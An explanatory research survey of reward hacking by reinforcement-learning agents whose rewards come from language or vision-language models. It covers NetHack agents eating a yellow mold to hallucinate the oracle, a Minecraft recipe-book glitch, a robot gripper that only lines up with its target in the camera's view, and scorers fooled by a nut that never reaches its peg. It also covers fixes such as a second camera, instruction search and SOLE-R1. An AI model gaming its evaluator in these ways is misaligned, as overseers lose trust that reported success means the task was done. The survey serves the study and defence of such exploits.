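In a repaired version of the task, success counted only if the hero stood beside the oracle and was not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved it, though less often than the original. Agents trained on the caption reward alone did only slightly better than agents trained without it. So agents trained on both rewards could learn the real task, and they learned the trick in the original version because it was easier to find or more reliable.

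### Did combining two rewards cause the misbehaviour?

Klissarov and colleagues call it misalignment by composition when an agent misbehaves while optimizing a combination of two rewards, even though each reward alone leads to aligned behaviour (behaviour that people would want). D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, also calls this wireheading, which means obtaining reward by interfering with the signal instead of doing the task.

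A simpler explanation is that the success check was faulty from the start, and the caption reward produced the first agent skilled enough to find the fault. Dharna and colleagues report that the Motif researchers speculated that the caption reward made the search more powerful and so exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. A commenter on D'Oro's post, who had talked with the author, gives much the same explanation.

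The argument for blaming the combination of rewards is that neither reward produced the trick alone. But an agent that never reaches the oracle, real or hallucinated, never receives the task reward, so it can't learn good or bad behaviour from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the task reward leads to aligned behaviour when a competent agent optimizes it, and given the faulty check, there is little reason to expect that it would.

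The repaired task also suggests that combining the rewards was not the problem. The agent learned to look for the real oracle after only one of the rewards was repaired, even though the task still combined both.

A similar exploit has appeared without a second reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI pretrained on videos of people playing Minecraft and then trained by reinforcement learning to obtain items. A glitch in the game's recipe book can make an item appear in the inventory without being crafted. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it, and the agent learned to use the glitch instead of crafting. Here, too, the reward depended on an appearance, and an agent with considerable prior skill learned to exploit that. However, another version of the agent, pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games, did not exploit the glitch. The researchers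 hypothesized that it was better at basic crafting. More skill therefore doesn't always lead to more exploitation, if it makes legitimate crafting easier.

The effect of the language model's size also fits the simpler account. In the oracle task, agents succeeded much more consistently with rewards from Llama 2 70B than with rewards from the 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions. Klissarov and colleagues don't separate real from hallucinated successes in this comparison. If most were hallucinated, as in the main experiment, a model that was better at evaluating messages led to more exploitation. In the early CLIP experiments, by contrast, behaviour that looked like reward hacking disappeared with bigger models. This difference makes sense if the fault there was in CLIP's own scores, because a bigger model can improve those, while a better language model can't fix a faulty check elsewhere in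 the program.

Dharna and colleagues note that earlier algorithms had not discovered the hallucination trick in this environment, but the comparison is imperfect because Klissarov and colleagues had changed the environment. In the standard version, agents could not eat most of the items they carried, so Klissarov and colleagues gave them a key for eating a random item. The trick may not have depended on this change, since the mold's corpse lay on the floor, but earlier agents had less opportunity to learn about eating in general.

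A direct test would be to take an agent that already has the survival skills, switch off the caption reward, and continue training on the faulty task reward alone. If the agent still learned to eat the mold, the composition of rewards would not be needed to explain the behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues report no such experiment, and the simpler account seems better on the available evidence. Their concept still captures a practical problem, because a developer who tried each reward separately would have seen one sensible agent, one hopeless agent, and no sign of the exploit.

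### A prompt in slightly different words

The trick also depended on how the researchers phrased their question to Llama. In a second prompt with nearly the same meaning, they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for a comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement with respect to the goal, where the original had asked about progress towards it. With a reward from this prompt, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the oracle, even when the hints about monsters, gold and stairs were unchanged.

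The wording affected the agent only through Llama's choices. Different choices lead to a different $R$, which changes what the agent practises early in training and therefore which route to the 50 points it finds first. A modest change in the value of stairs relative to corpses might be enough to change the route. Klissarov and colleagues don't report which messages' rewards rose or fell, so this is a guess. When the task was to raise the in-game score, the new wording made no significant difference, perhaps because an agent can raise its score in many ways and doesn't depend on finding one trick.

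The check was still faulty with the second prompt, and another random seed or a longer training run might have led the same agent to the yellow mold. In *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro concludes that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether such a system will be aligned.

### Can an agent farm messages?

The captions themselves have not caused any of the problems so far. But a reward for messages is an obvious target for farming, in which an agent repeats an easy action because it keeps producing a rewarded message. Dividing the reward by $N(m)^\beta$ guards against this. The table gives the total reward that an agent can collect from one message in one episode, as a multiple of the first reward for that message.

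| Times the message appears | No division ($\beta=0$) | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.198 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.202 |

With an exponent of 1, the total reward from repeating a message grows slowly but without limit. An exponent of 3 limits the total to about 1.202 times the first reward, so repeating the message for the rest of the episode adds at most about a fifth. The count resets each episode.

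Klissarov and colleagues tried different exponents and thresholds on the score task and found that most worked about equally well, except an exponent of 0, which removes the division. Llama's choices encouraged the agent to interact with objects such as armour and weapons, as a human player would. But the agent had no action for using them in this task, and it ended up in endless loops, trying to do things it could not. Of the published results, this is the closest to message farming. It fits the definition of an exploit if the agent kept earning caption reward in these loops, which seems likely, but the researchers don't report how much it collected or which messages it repeated.

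The division applies to exact strings, so "\$ - 3 gold pieces." and "\$ - 4 gold pieces." count as different messages, as do the messages reporting the deaths of a newt and a gecko. An agent can therefore keep earning the full reward by varying messages that are easy to trigger instead of repeating one. For gold and monsters this is mostly harmless, because finding more of them is part of playing well.

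Some other high-scoring messages have little to do with playing well. "It's a wall." is on the list of the most preferred messages, alongside "You descend the stairs." Klissarov and colleagues also found that Llama tended to prefer longer messages, whatever their content. The message "Everything looks SO boring now." is at the bottom of the ranking, presumably because it reads like a complaint. NetHack prints it when a hallucination wears off, so the low score would have penalized the agent for recovering. It had no effect because the threshold turns low scores into zero.

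The researchers also wrote prompts for particular styles of play, and the odd messages these prompts favoured are easier to connect with behaviour. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints, a prompt that favoured combat raised the ranking of "You hit the newt.", but also of "You miss the newt." and "The jackal bites!" An agent can collect the last two by fighting badly, but this one killed 150 percent more monsters, so those messages didn't replace the ones it gets for fighting well. A prompt that favoured going down the dungeon raised the ranking of "You swap places with your kitten." and increased descents by only 17 percent. Rewarding the agent for swapping places with its kitten may have contributed to the weak result, but Klissarov and colleagues did not test this.

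### Asking the language model during training

Later NetHack systems have reused this method. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) contains almost the same prompt for comparing two game descriptions, and *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, 2025) uses a language model's feedback to design a separate reward for each of several skills. The most informative follow-up on farming is ONI, which Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) present in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. They built it to remove the need for messages collected in advance.

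ONI sends messages from the agent's own play to a language model during training. In the simplest version, the model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the system stores the label and gives the agent a reward of 1 or 0 whenever the message appears again. A second version trains a classifier on the labels so that it can also reward unlabelled messages. A third version has the model compare pairs of messages, as Motif does. The classifier version matched Motif on every task except the oracle task, where it still did well.

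Collecting labels during training partly addresses the problem from the Pong experiments in section 1, where the reward network had learned from play unlike the agent's later play. An ONI agent that reaches a new part of the dungeon gets labels for what it finds there. But the system labels each message only once. If "It's a wall." received a favourable label, it would keep that label even if the agent later made a habit of walking into walls.

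Zheng and colleagues report no message farming, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred. They publish success rates and measures of progress such as gold and dungeon level, and say little about how individual agents played. All their versions also divide the reward by the cube of the message count, which removes the easiest way to farm. They knew that agents can hack the oracle task, but kept it because they considered it still a hard problem with a rare reward. We therefore can't tell from their oracle results how many agents found the oracle and how many found a yellow mold.

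Zheng and colleagues removed the division in one comparison, where the reward came from a much simpler scorer. It sums standard word embeddings for the current message and for a written description of the goal, then takes the cosine between the two sums. The agent performed about as well as agents trained with a language model when the division was kept, but its success rate was zero in all three tasks they tried without it. The failed agents may have farmed the reward by repeating whichever message best resembled the goal, or the reward may have been too uninformative to learn from because nearly every message earned some reward. Zheng and colleagues don't describe how these agents behaved, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

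The same scorer failed to distinguish goals that used similar words but had opposite meanings. One goal told the agent to collect gold and avoid combat, and another told it to fight and leave the gold alone. The two agents behaved almost identically, because both descriptions mention gold and combat, and a sum of word embeddings largely ignores which one the agent is supposed to avoid. The versions of ONI that queried a language model about each message produced different agents for the two goals.

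Another failure in ONI involved the blank message, which the agent gets on most screens. In the version that compares pairs of messages, Zheng and colleagues tried storing each distinct message only once. The blank message then became one of about 70,000, the language model seldom judged it, and the agent failed to learn. They suspect that the reward network no longer reliably scored the most frequent messages, which matter most because the agent sees them so often. Farming is an unlikely explanation, because even if the blank message had a very high score, its total reward over an episode could have been at most 1.2 times the reward for its first appearance.

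## How have agents fooled models that are asked whether a task is done?

A generative scorer judges whether, or how far, a task is done, unlike the language models in the NetHack experiments, which rated game messages. In two experiments, robot arms exploited such scorers. One learned to line up with its target in the camera's view instead of reaching it. The other collected reward for putting a nut on a peg without ever putting it there. Both teams also tried to fix the problem.

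### An arm that only looked close

Three students on a reinforcement learning course at Stanford University ran the first experiment in 2025. They suspected that the 2017 exploit, in which a gripper only appeared to hold an object, would recur with a model as the judge. They chose FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to move its gripper to a red sphere. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the sphere appears at a random point up to 15 centimetres from the gripper's starting position along each axis. An attempt succeeds if the gripper ends up within 5 centimetres of the sphere.

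The scorer was Gemma 3 27B, a vision-language model from Google. It received an image from one camera, a written prompt and example images with scores the students had chosen by hand.

Before training an agent, the students placed the gripper at various positions and compared Gemma's scores with the true distance to the sphere. When the gripper and the sphere were equally far from the camera, the scores tracked closeness fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6. When one was directly behind the other from the camera's viewpoint, the correlation was −0.2. At random positions it was 0.1, so the scores usually contained very little information about distance.

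Some simple geometry explains why depth is difficult. A camera maps a point at sideways position $x$ and depth $z$ to the horizontal image position

$$u=f\,\frac{x}{z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that $f$ is 500 and the sphere is 0.10 metres to the side of the camera's axis and 1.00 metre away. It then appears at $u=50$. The table compares three positions of the gripper.

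| Gripper's position relative to the sphere | $x$, $z$ in metres | $u$ | Distance in the image | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly nearer the camera | 0.098, 0.98 | 50 | 0 pixels | 2 cm |
| Much nearer the camera | 0.088, 0.88 | 50 | 0 pixels | 12 cm |
| To one side | 0.140, 1.00 | 70 | 20 pixels | 4 cm |

The gripper covers the same spot in the image whether it is 2 or 12 centimetres away. At 12 centimetres it looks about 11 percent larger and the arm bends a little differently, but a scorer could easily miss these differences. A scorer that goes by distance in the image would also give a higher score to a failed attempt 12 centimetres away than to a successful one 4 centimetres to the side.

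In their prompt, the students asked Gemma for exactly this measure, the negative distance in pixels between gripper and sphere. They added that if the sphere was not visible, it must be hidden behind the gripper and was therefore probably close to it. A careful person following these instructions would also give a perfect score to a gripper that blocks the view of the sphere from 12 centimetres away. The prompt therefore seems to have contributed at least as much to the problem as the model's weak spatial reasoning, which is the students' explanation. But Gemma also measured pixel distances poorly, since accurate measurements would have given a correlation close to 1 across the image, not 0.6.

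### What the arm learned

The students then trained an agent on Gemma's scores and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80 percent of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor from the camera through the sphere. The camera pointed across the table at 45 degrees, and the gripper's errors along the table's two axes had a correlation of 0.90, as one would expect if the gripper was stopping too near or too far along the camera's line of sight.

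The trained agent succeeded in only 7 percent of episodes. An arm that never moved would succeed in about 2 percent, because that share of possible targets is within 5 centimetres of the starting position. The agent had clearly learned something, but it did only slightly better than a motionless arm.

This is good evidence of an exploit, because the students had identified the scorer's blind spot before training and the agent's errors then fell along it. If the reward signal had simply been too weak to learn from, the final positions would more likely have scattered in all directions. Still, the corridor had a standard deviation of 8 centimetres, which exceeds the 5-centimetre threshold for success, so poor aim may explain some of the failures. The students also write that the agent achieved high scores, but they don't give the values, so we can't tell how successful it looked to the scorer.

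Their report has other weaknesses. It covers only one environment, and one passage gives the success rate as 0 percent instead of 7. Training took about 35 hours because Gemma had to score so many images, which the students say limited the number of runs. Another run might have produced a different success rate, though it would be surprising if the corridor disappeared.

### A second camera

To repair the reward, the students had half of the parallel environments send Gemma a side view and the other half a front view. The success rate rose to 41 percent, and 95 percent of episodes ended within 12 centimetres of the sphere. A motionless arm would be that close in about 27 percent of episodes. The corridor also disappeared.

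The students used two fixed camera views, although they call this randomizing the camera. Two views are enough in principle, because the gripper lines up with the sphere in both only when it is at the sphere. The gripper can block the front camera's view of the sphere from many positions, but in most of them the side view shows a gap between the two. Asking for a distance in pixels in the prompt then does little harm, because small distances in two different views imply a small distance in space. The repair therefore doesn't show that Gemma became better at judging depth.

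The agent also can't adapt its behaviour to the camera, because FetchReach normally gives it coordinates instead of images. One policy therefore has to score well from both sides. A robot that acts on the same camera image as its scorer might learn a separate way to fool the scorer for each view.

Showing a model several views at once is less reliable than having it score each view separately. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts. In one failed attempt, a gripper never closed on some grapes. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between its jaws, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. A model that received all three views answered that the attempt had succeeded. In the Stanford repair, Gemma scored two views separately, so it never had to reconcile them in one answer, and training favoured behaviour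 that scored well on average.

### A grid world with a flat score

The students also tried CLIP as a scorer in a 5-by-5 grid world, including the outer walls, seen from above. A red triangle had to reach a green square, and the goal description was "grid with red triangle on top of green square". There were so few possible states that the students could compute the CLIP score for all of them and check whether any unfinished state scored as high as the goal.

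No agent fooled CLIP in the students' experiment. CLIP scored the goal highest, but it scored every other position between about 0.53 and 0.58, whether the triangle was next to the square or on the far side of the grid. The agent moved at random and never learned the task. The students attribute this to the scores not indicating which way to move, which would make it a signal-limited failure.

This explanation may be incomplete, because the same learning algorithm had easily solved the task with a reward given only at the goal. In the standard version of this environment, an episode ends when the triangle reaches the square. If that was also true here, an agent that received about 0.55 for every step it spent elsewhere could have collected more reward by staying away from the goal. The students don't report how the agent's total reward compared with the reward for finishing.

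Gemma did much better in flat worlds like this one. Agents trained on its scores succeeded in 100 percent of episodes on the grid and 93 percent in a game where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers. A single image from above shows everything that matters in both worlds, so agents have no hidden depth to exploit.

### A nut that never reaches the peg

The agent in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* exploited yes-or-no answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model received five frames spread over the attempt so far and the instruction "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg", and had to answer 1 if the task was done in the last frame and 0 otherwise. In Assemble-Nut, the task mentioned in section 1, the reward from these answers rose during training while true success stayed at zero in all five runs. The agent failed even though it could,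 at any step, choose an action from a second policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations.

The paper doesn't describe what the arm did instead, but judging by Qwen's errors, it may well have learned to hold the nut somewhere on the way to the peg. Qwen often answered 1 when the arm had merely picked up the nut. When the researchers tested Qwen on clips from expert demonstrations, it answered 1 for 5.3 percent of clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg and for only 0.6 percent of clips in which it was, so completing the task made a positive answer about nine times less likely.

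The researchers designed this example to make the effect easy to see. Qwen scored every time step, which they consider too slow for practical use on a robot. In their other experiments, it gave one answer at the end of each episode, so an agent could not collect reward for false positives before then.

### Rewriting the instruction

Their fix, Demo2Reward, leaves the scorer unchanged and searches for an instruction that makes its answers more accurate. The search happens before the agent is trained and uses three successful demonstrations for each simulated task and ten for a real robot. Each demonstration of $T$ steps yields $T$ clips. The first clip contains one step, the second two, and so on. Each clip has a label for whether the task was done by its last frame.

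A second model, which the researchers call the meta-critic, then rewrites the instruction. It receives the current instruction, one labelled demonstration, the scorer's error rates and five clips that the scorer judged wrongly. It explains in a few sentences what might be causing the mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The scorer judges the clips again under the new wording, and the new instruction replaces the old one if it achieves a higher value of

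$$\hat{\mathcal O}(p)=\mathrm{TNR}(p)+\lambda\,\mathrm{TPR}(p), \qquad \lambda=0.01$$

$p$ is the instruction. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the scorer rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The process repeats 100 times.

Because $\lambda$ is small, false positives lower an instruction's score far more than missed successes do. A perfect instruction would get 1.01. An instruction that accepts every finished clip but also 1 percent of the unfinished ones gets $0.99+0.01=1.00$. An instruction that makes the scorer always answer 0 also gets 1.00, because it rejects every unfinished clip, but an agent could neither exploit that reward nor learn from it.

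The search rarely recovered once it had found an instruction that made the scorer always output zero, probably because a replacement had to accept some finished clips while allowing almost no false positives. The researchers therefore ran the search ten times for each task, five times with each of two meta-critics, and kept the best instruction. They published the scorer's error rates for four tasks.

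| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg (Assemble-Nut) | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The scorer was most clearly too generous on the can task. On the stick task, it always returned zero under the original instruction, so the reward signal was missing rather than exploitable. Demo2Reward helped with both tasks. On the square nut task, it removed a few false positives but also most of the correct acceptances.

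These error rates are probably too low. The search could test up to 1,000 instructions per task on clips from only three demonstrations, and the rates in the table come from the same clips. An instruction might do well on them by luck, because small changes in wording can affect a model's verdict considerably. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave models the same robot recordings with the same instruction in different wordings. When they rewrote descriptions of actions as descriptions of the goal, or the reverse, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 26 percent of the recordings as a success under one wording and a failure under another. For Gemma 3 27B, the model in the Stanford experiment, the figure was 32 percent.

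The clips also come only from successful demonstrations, so the unfinished ones show an expert partway through the task. They don't show states such as a dropped nut or an arm held in a strange pose. An agent learning by trial and error will produce many such states, and an instruction that gives no false positives on expert clips may still give false positives on these.

### What the new instructions ask for

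Some of the rewritten instructions are like those a careful engineer might write. In the instruction for the can, the scorer should answer 1 only if the can sits stably in a compartment and the gripper has let go of it. In the one for putting a lid on a pot, the scorer should reject any frame in which the gripper still touches the lid or is directly over it in a holding pose. This rules out the hovering lid from section 1, at least if the scorer can see whether the gripper is touching the lid.

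Current models have difficulty judging whether a nut is fully seated. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models on assembly tasks in which success depends on contact, and none achieved a balanced accuracy above 0.60 (guessing gives 0.50). A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B achieved 0.49. A scorer that can't tell whether the nut is seated can avoid false positives only by rejecting nearly everything, which may be why the scorer accepted so few clips in which the square-nut task was finished.

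Other instructions are odd. The one for the stick calls it red, although it is blue. The researchers suggest that such descriptions fit the way the model represents the scene. In one task, the robot has to close a box with its cover. Two instructions from repeated searches require the robot to have lifted the box off the table, so a person who followed them would reject a properly closed box on the table. Yet the agents trained with these instructions were about as successful as the others. Reading an instruction is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether it will work as a reward.

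The instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout. The dot is probably the simulator's marker for the goal position. If so, part of the improvement on this task comes from a clue that would not exist in a real kitchen.

### Did the agents learn the tasks?

The researchers trained agents on four tasks from Meta-World, the set of simulated tasks used in the FuRL experiments, with ten random seeds. Even with the simulator's success signal as the reward, agents peaked at success rates of about 60 to 80 percent. They did much worse with Qwen and the original instructions. Demo2Reward raised the success rate by up to 40 percent, which seems to mean percentage points, and nearly matched the results from the simulator's signal on the coffee task. Agents also improved on the can and square-nut tasks, which come from a different set. The improvement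 on the square-nut task is surprising because the scorer had accepted only 6.7 percent of clips of the finished task, but agents can apparently learn from rare rewards if few of them are wrong.

Several other scorers did worse than Demo2Reward on the Meta-World tasks, including the model from *RoboReward*, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B further trained on robot recordings. Agents trained on its rewards didn't succeed consistently, even with different ways of converting its five-point scores into rewards. The researchers suspect that what the model had learned from real robots didn't carry over to the simulator.

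Some obvious ways to improve the original scorer did not help either. On the two tasks where the researchers compared alternatives, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen at best matched the 8-billion-parameter one. Agents also did worse when the scorer explained its answer or was given an example demonstration along with the attempt. Schroeder and colleagues found that agents can exploit larger commercial models too, including GPT-5 and Gemini.

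Using a probability threshold, as in *VLAW*, takes less work to reduce false positives than searching for a better instruction. But a threshold only filters out answers to which the model assigns a low probability. If Qwen assigns a high probability to success when the nut is in the gripper instead of on the peg, a stricter threshold may reject true successes before it rejects this false one. A new instruction can change which state gets a high probability. Neither paper compares the two methods.

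The researchers plot only true success for the agents trained with Demo2Reward, not the reward they collected. The remaining gap to the simulator's signal could therefore come from false positives that the agents still exploit or from successes that the scorer misses.

In the test on a real robot, a Franka arm started with a lid in its gripper and had to put it on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the success rate was 20 percent higher with Demo2Reward than with the original instruction, and about the same as with a hand-written success rule. This is encouraging, since the agent received no reward other than Qwen's answers. But the test used only three seeds, and the rule that measured true success checked the position of the arm, not the lid. The arm had to come within 2.5 centimetres of a target position horizontally and 3.5 centimetres vertically. If the target is where the arm would be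 with the lid resting on the pot, the rule would count an arm holding the lid 3 centimetres too high as a success, while the rewritten instruction tells Qwen to reject it.

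## Is a scorer that watches video harder to exploit than one that sees single frames?

In the Stanford experiment, Gemma scored one image at a time, and the agent learned to line up its gripper with the target from the camera's viewpoint. A scorer that receives video can compare the scene before and after the agent acted. But video alone doesn't prevent exploits, since the Qwen model that rewarded an agent for an unfinished assembly task received five frames of each attempt. The best evidence on video scorers suggests that their training data matters a great deal. It is harder to tell how much the extra frames help, because researchers have usually changed several other things at the same time.

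### What a sequence of frames adds

Many instructions describe a change, such as opening a faucet or pushing a can, but a single frame shows only one moment. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) illustrates the problem with 20 images of a robot arm at a faucet. The arm had completed the task in ten of them, and in the other ten it was in almost the same position but had not touched the faucet. A vision-language model judged the images much more accurately when it also received two frames from an expert's attempt, one from the start and one from the moment of success. The test is tiny, and it isn't quite a test of video because the extra frames came from a different attempt. But the first frame of a video would give the scorer similar information, since it shows the faucet before the arm turns it.

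Video can also help distinguish holding an object from lining up with it. If a gripper is holding a lid, the lid moves when the gripper does. However, the scorer can only use this clue if the agent moves. An agent that stops in front of the lid produces nearly identical frames that add little information beyond a single frame, and training will favour stopping there if it scores well. In 2017, people rewarded a robot hand for appearing to grasp an object even though they were watching clips of one to two seconds rather than still images.

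Even if the agent moves, an arm can block the camera's view for a whole attempt, or a motion can resemble the task without achieving it. The agents in section 2 that froze or stepped sideways instead of walking normally had a video scorer, ViCLIP.

Most video scorers also receive only a sample of the frames. Suppose a scorer gets $n$ evenly spaced frames, including the first and last, from an attempt that lasts $D$ seconds. An event of $d$ seconds at a random moment then appears in at least one frame with a probability of roughly

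$$P=\min\left(1,\ \frac{(n-1)\,d}{D}\right)$$

For a button press of 0.3 seconds in a 20-second attempt, this gives a 4.5 percent chance of capturing the press with four frames, 13.5 percent with ten and 46.5 percent with 32. If the press leaves no visible trace, the scorer will usually miss a success. It can also miss an event that spoils an attempt, which produces a false positive. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), which presents an open model for judging success in robot videos, lists contact with the target, spillage and recovery among the events that sparse sampling can miss.

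### RoboCLIP and one score per episode

Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, gave an agent a single score for each whole episode. The scorer was S3D, a network trained on short clips of people doing everyday activities and on descriptions of those clips. None of the clips showed a robot. The researchers recorded 128 steps of the agent's behaviour, kept 32 frames and turned them into an embedding $\mathbf z^v$. They did the same with a description of the task, or with a video of someone doing it, to get $\mathbf z^d$. The reward was

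$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{before the last step}\\ \mathbf z^d\cdot\mathbf z^v & \text{at the last step } T\end{cases}$$

An agent can't collect this reward frame by frame by freezing in one promising pose. But the score still measures resemblance, not completion.

Agents in Meta-World learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button when given the text "robot closing green drawer" and two similar phrases. They earned more than twice as much true reward as agents trained with GAIL and AIRL, two established methods for imitating a demonstration. In a simulated kitchen, where text matched the images poorly, one video of a successful attempt was enough to teach an agent to move a kettle and open two kinds of cabinet.

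The agents also copied the style of the demonstrations. In one video, the robot twirled its wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The trained agent also twirled its wrist, but it missed the handle and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge. This was not an exploit, since the cabinet did open, but it suggests that the score depended heavily on the motion. An agent that made the same motion a few centimetres further away might have earned a good score with the cabinet still closed. Sontakke and colleagues report that on harder tasks the arm sometimes approached the object but failed to complete the task. They don't give the scores of those attempts.

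The way Sontakke and colleagues chose which agent to report makes exploits even harder to find. They trained for a fixed number of steps, then reported the version of the agent with the highest true task reward. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent closes the drawer in 80 percent of attempts halfway through training, then discovers a sweeping motion that scores higher but leaves the drawer open. The researchers would report the version from halfway through, and the exploit would not appear in the results. In the CLIP experiments on humanoids, the researchers instead picked the policy with the highest CLIP reward, so their results were more likely to include exploits. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that their rule requires a true reward, and that without one a person would have to monitor the agent.

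They also tried a single-frame scorer, which used CLIP to compare the last image of each episode with the text. The agents performed very poorly, and the researchers suggest this is because a still image lacks information about motion. But CLIP and S3D are different networks trained on different data, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the missing frames were responsible.

### SOLE-R1 and a score for every timestep

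Schroeder and colleagues' work on SOLE-R1 is the most detailed study of exploits under a video scorer. The model writes out its reasoning and a progress estimate at every timestep. Its input contains the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. In the prompt for training agents, the frames show three moments (the first, the previous and the current one), each from an external camera and a camera on the robot's wrist.

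The model first generates a description of what has changed since the previous timestep, whether the change brought the goal closer, and what remains to be done. If the robot drops a lid it was carrying towards a pot, the description should include the fall and the estimate should go down. The previous estimate roughly summarizes what happened between the first frame and the last two. Errors in it can also carry over into the new estimate, so the researchers left the previous estimate out of about 30 percent of the training examples.

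They started from Qwen3-VL-8B and built 1.2 million examples of reasoning about progress from 41,000 robot videos. Demonstrations by experts contain few mistakes, whereas an agent that starts with random actions makes little else. The researchers therefore created failures in two ways:

- In simulation, they inserted random actions into expert demonstrations at various points. Some of the resulting attempts ended in failure, and in others the robot recovered and rejoined the demonstration.
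- In real videos, where they couldn't change the robot's actions, they played short segments backwards. An object that had been approaching its goal then appeared to move away from it.

The simulator also supplied the correct progress values. Let $y_t$ be a weighted sum of two distances, from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal. Progress is then

$$v_t=\frac{\max(y)-y_t}{\max(y)-\min(y)}$$

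where the maximum and minimum run over the attempt. The value is 0 when the distances are greatest and 1 when they are smallest. (Taken literally, this would label the best moment of a failed attempt as complete. The researchers may have used the range of the original demonstration instead, but they don't say so.) For real videos, progress was simply the fraction of the demonstration that had passed, so a reversed segment had falling values.

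The failures covered every stage of a task. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers distinguished seven stages, from failing to approach the object to putting it down, and gave each an equal share of the examples. The model thus received many examples of a gripper near a handle it had not pulled. The model first learned to reproduce the written reasoning and the progress values. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for accurate values, because the number makes up only a small part of each written answer.

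### Forty tasks from random actions

Schroeder and colleagues then trained robots on 40 tasks, 34 in simulation and six on real arms. Each robot started with random actions, had no demonstrations to copy, and received no reward except the scorer's. Only the researchers could access the true success signal.

With SOLE-R1 as the scorer, robots succeeded at least 50 percent of the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini. Robots scored by specialized reward models that estimate progress without written reasoning, including Robometer and the model from *RoboReward*, almost never succeeded outside Meta-World. An attempt counted as a success if the robot met the condition at any moment, so lifting a can and then dropping it was enough. This rule made the task easier with every scorer, so the success rates overstate how often the robots finished in the desired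 state.

The failures also differed in kind. Those with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were mainly exploits, while those with SOLE-R1 were more often signal-limited (see section 1). In the signal-limited cases, robots hovered near an object or repeatedly tapped a handle while the estimate stayed low, and they never found actions that raised it.

The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure to one main type of error.

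| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell an object's state from an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on a scene that looked close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

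The first three errors recurred with all the models. Brief contacts are a problem even for a scorer that evaluates every timestep, because the real robots recorded only one observation per second. When the view was incomplete, SOLE-R1 usually gave a low score, which made it harder to exploit but also withheld reward from robots that were close to succeeding. SOLE-R1 typically gave only a moderate score to a scene that merely looked close to the goal, such as a gripper beside a handle.

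The models differ most clearly on the fourth error. General-purpose models often judged that the robot had lifted an object when the view of it was blocked, or had grasped it when the two were merely close. A robot can produce both situations without much skill. Schroeder and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 attempts belonged to each model, so small differences in the table may not mean much, but the gap between 9 percent and 35 to 42 percent is large.

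### How much of this comes from watching video?

The researchers also removed parts of SOLE-R1's training and trained the robots again. These tests are the best evidence of what made the model harder to exploit, because every version started from the same vision-language model.

| Removed from training | Effect when robots trained on the scores |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | More signal-limited failures; scores stayed flat and reacted late to small but important changes |
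| Failed attempts created with random actions (reversed segments stayed in) | Substantially more exploits |
| General examples about space and about changes between images | Less success overall and more exploits |

The most informative result is in the second row, where a scorer trained only on expert videos, even with some segments reversed, gave too much credit to grippers that hovered near objects or hid a failure from the camera. A reversed video shows an expert's movements backward, but it doesn't show a gripper closing beside an object and coming up empty. So a video scorer can still be easy to exploit if its training data lacks the kinds of failure that agents produce.

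None of these tests reduced the number of frames, and the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini doesn't isolate the effect of frame count either. SOLE-R1 received three moments from two cameras, while the general-purpose models received two moments from one. SOLE-R1 had also learned to estimate progress from robot videos, whereas the others relied on a prompt. On the real robots, GPT-5 and Gemini scored only ten of the 20 timesteps, partly because they were slower, taking eight to nine seconds per frame in a speed test where SOLE-R1 took one. The team was also testing its own model, and its choices of tasks, prompts and settings could have unintentionally favoured SOLE-R1.

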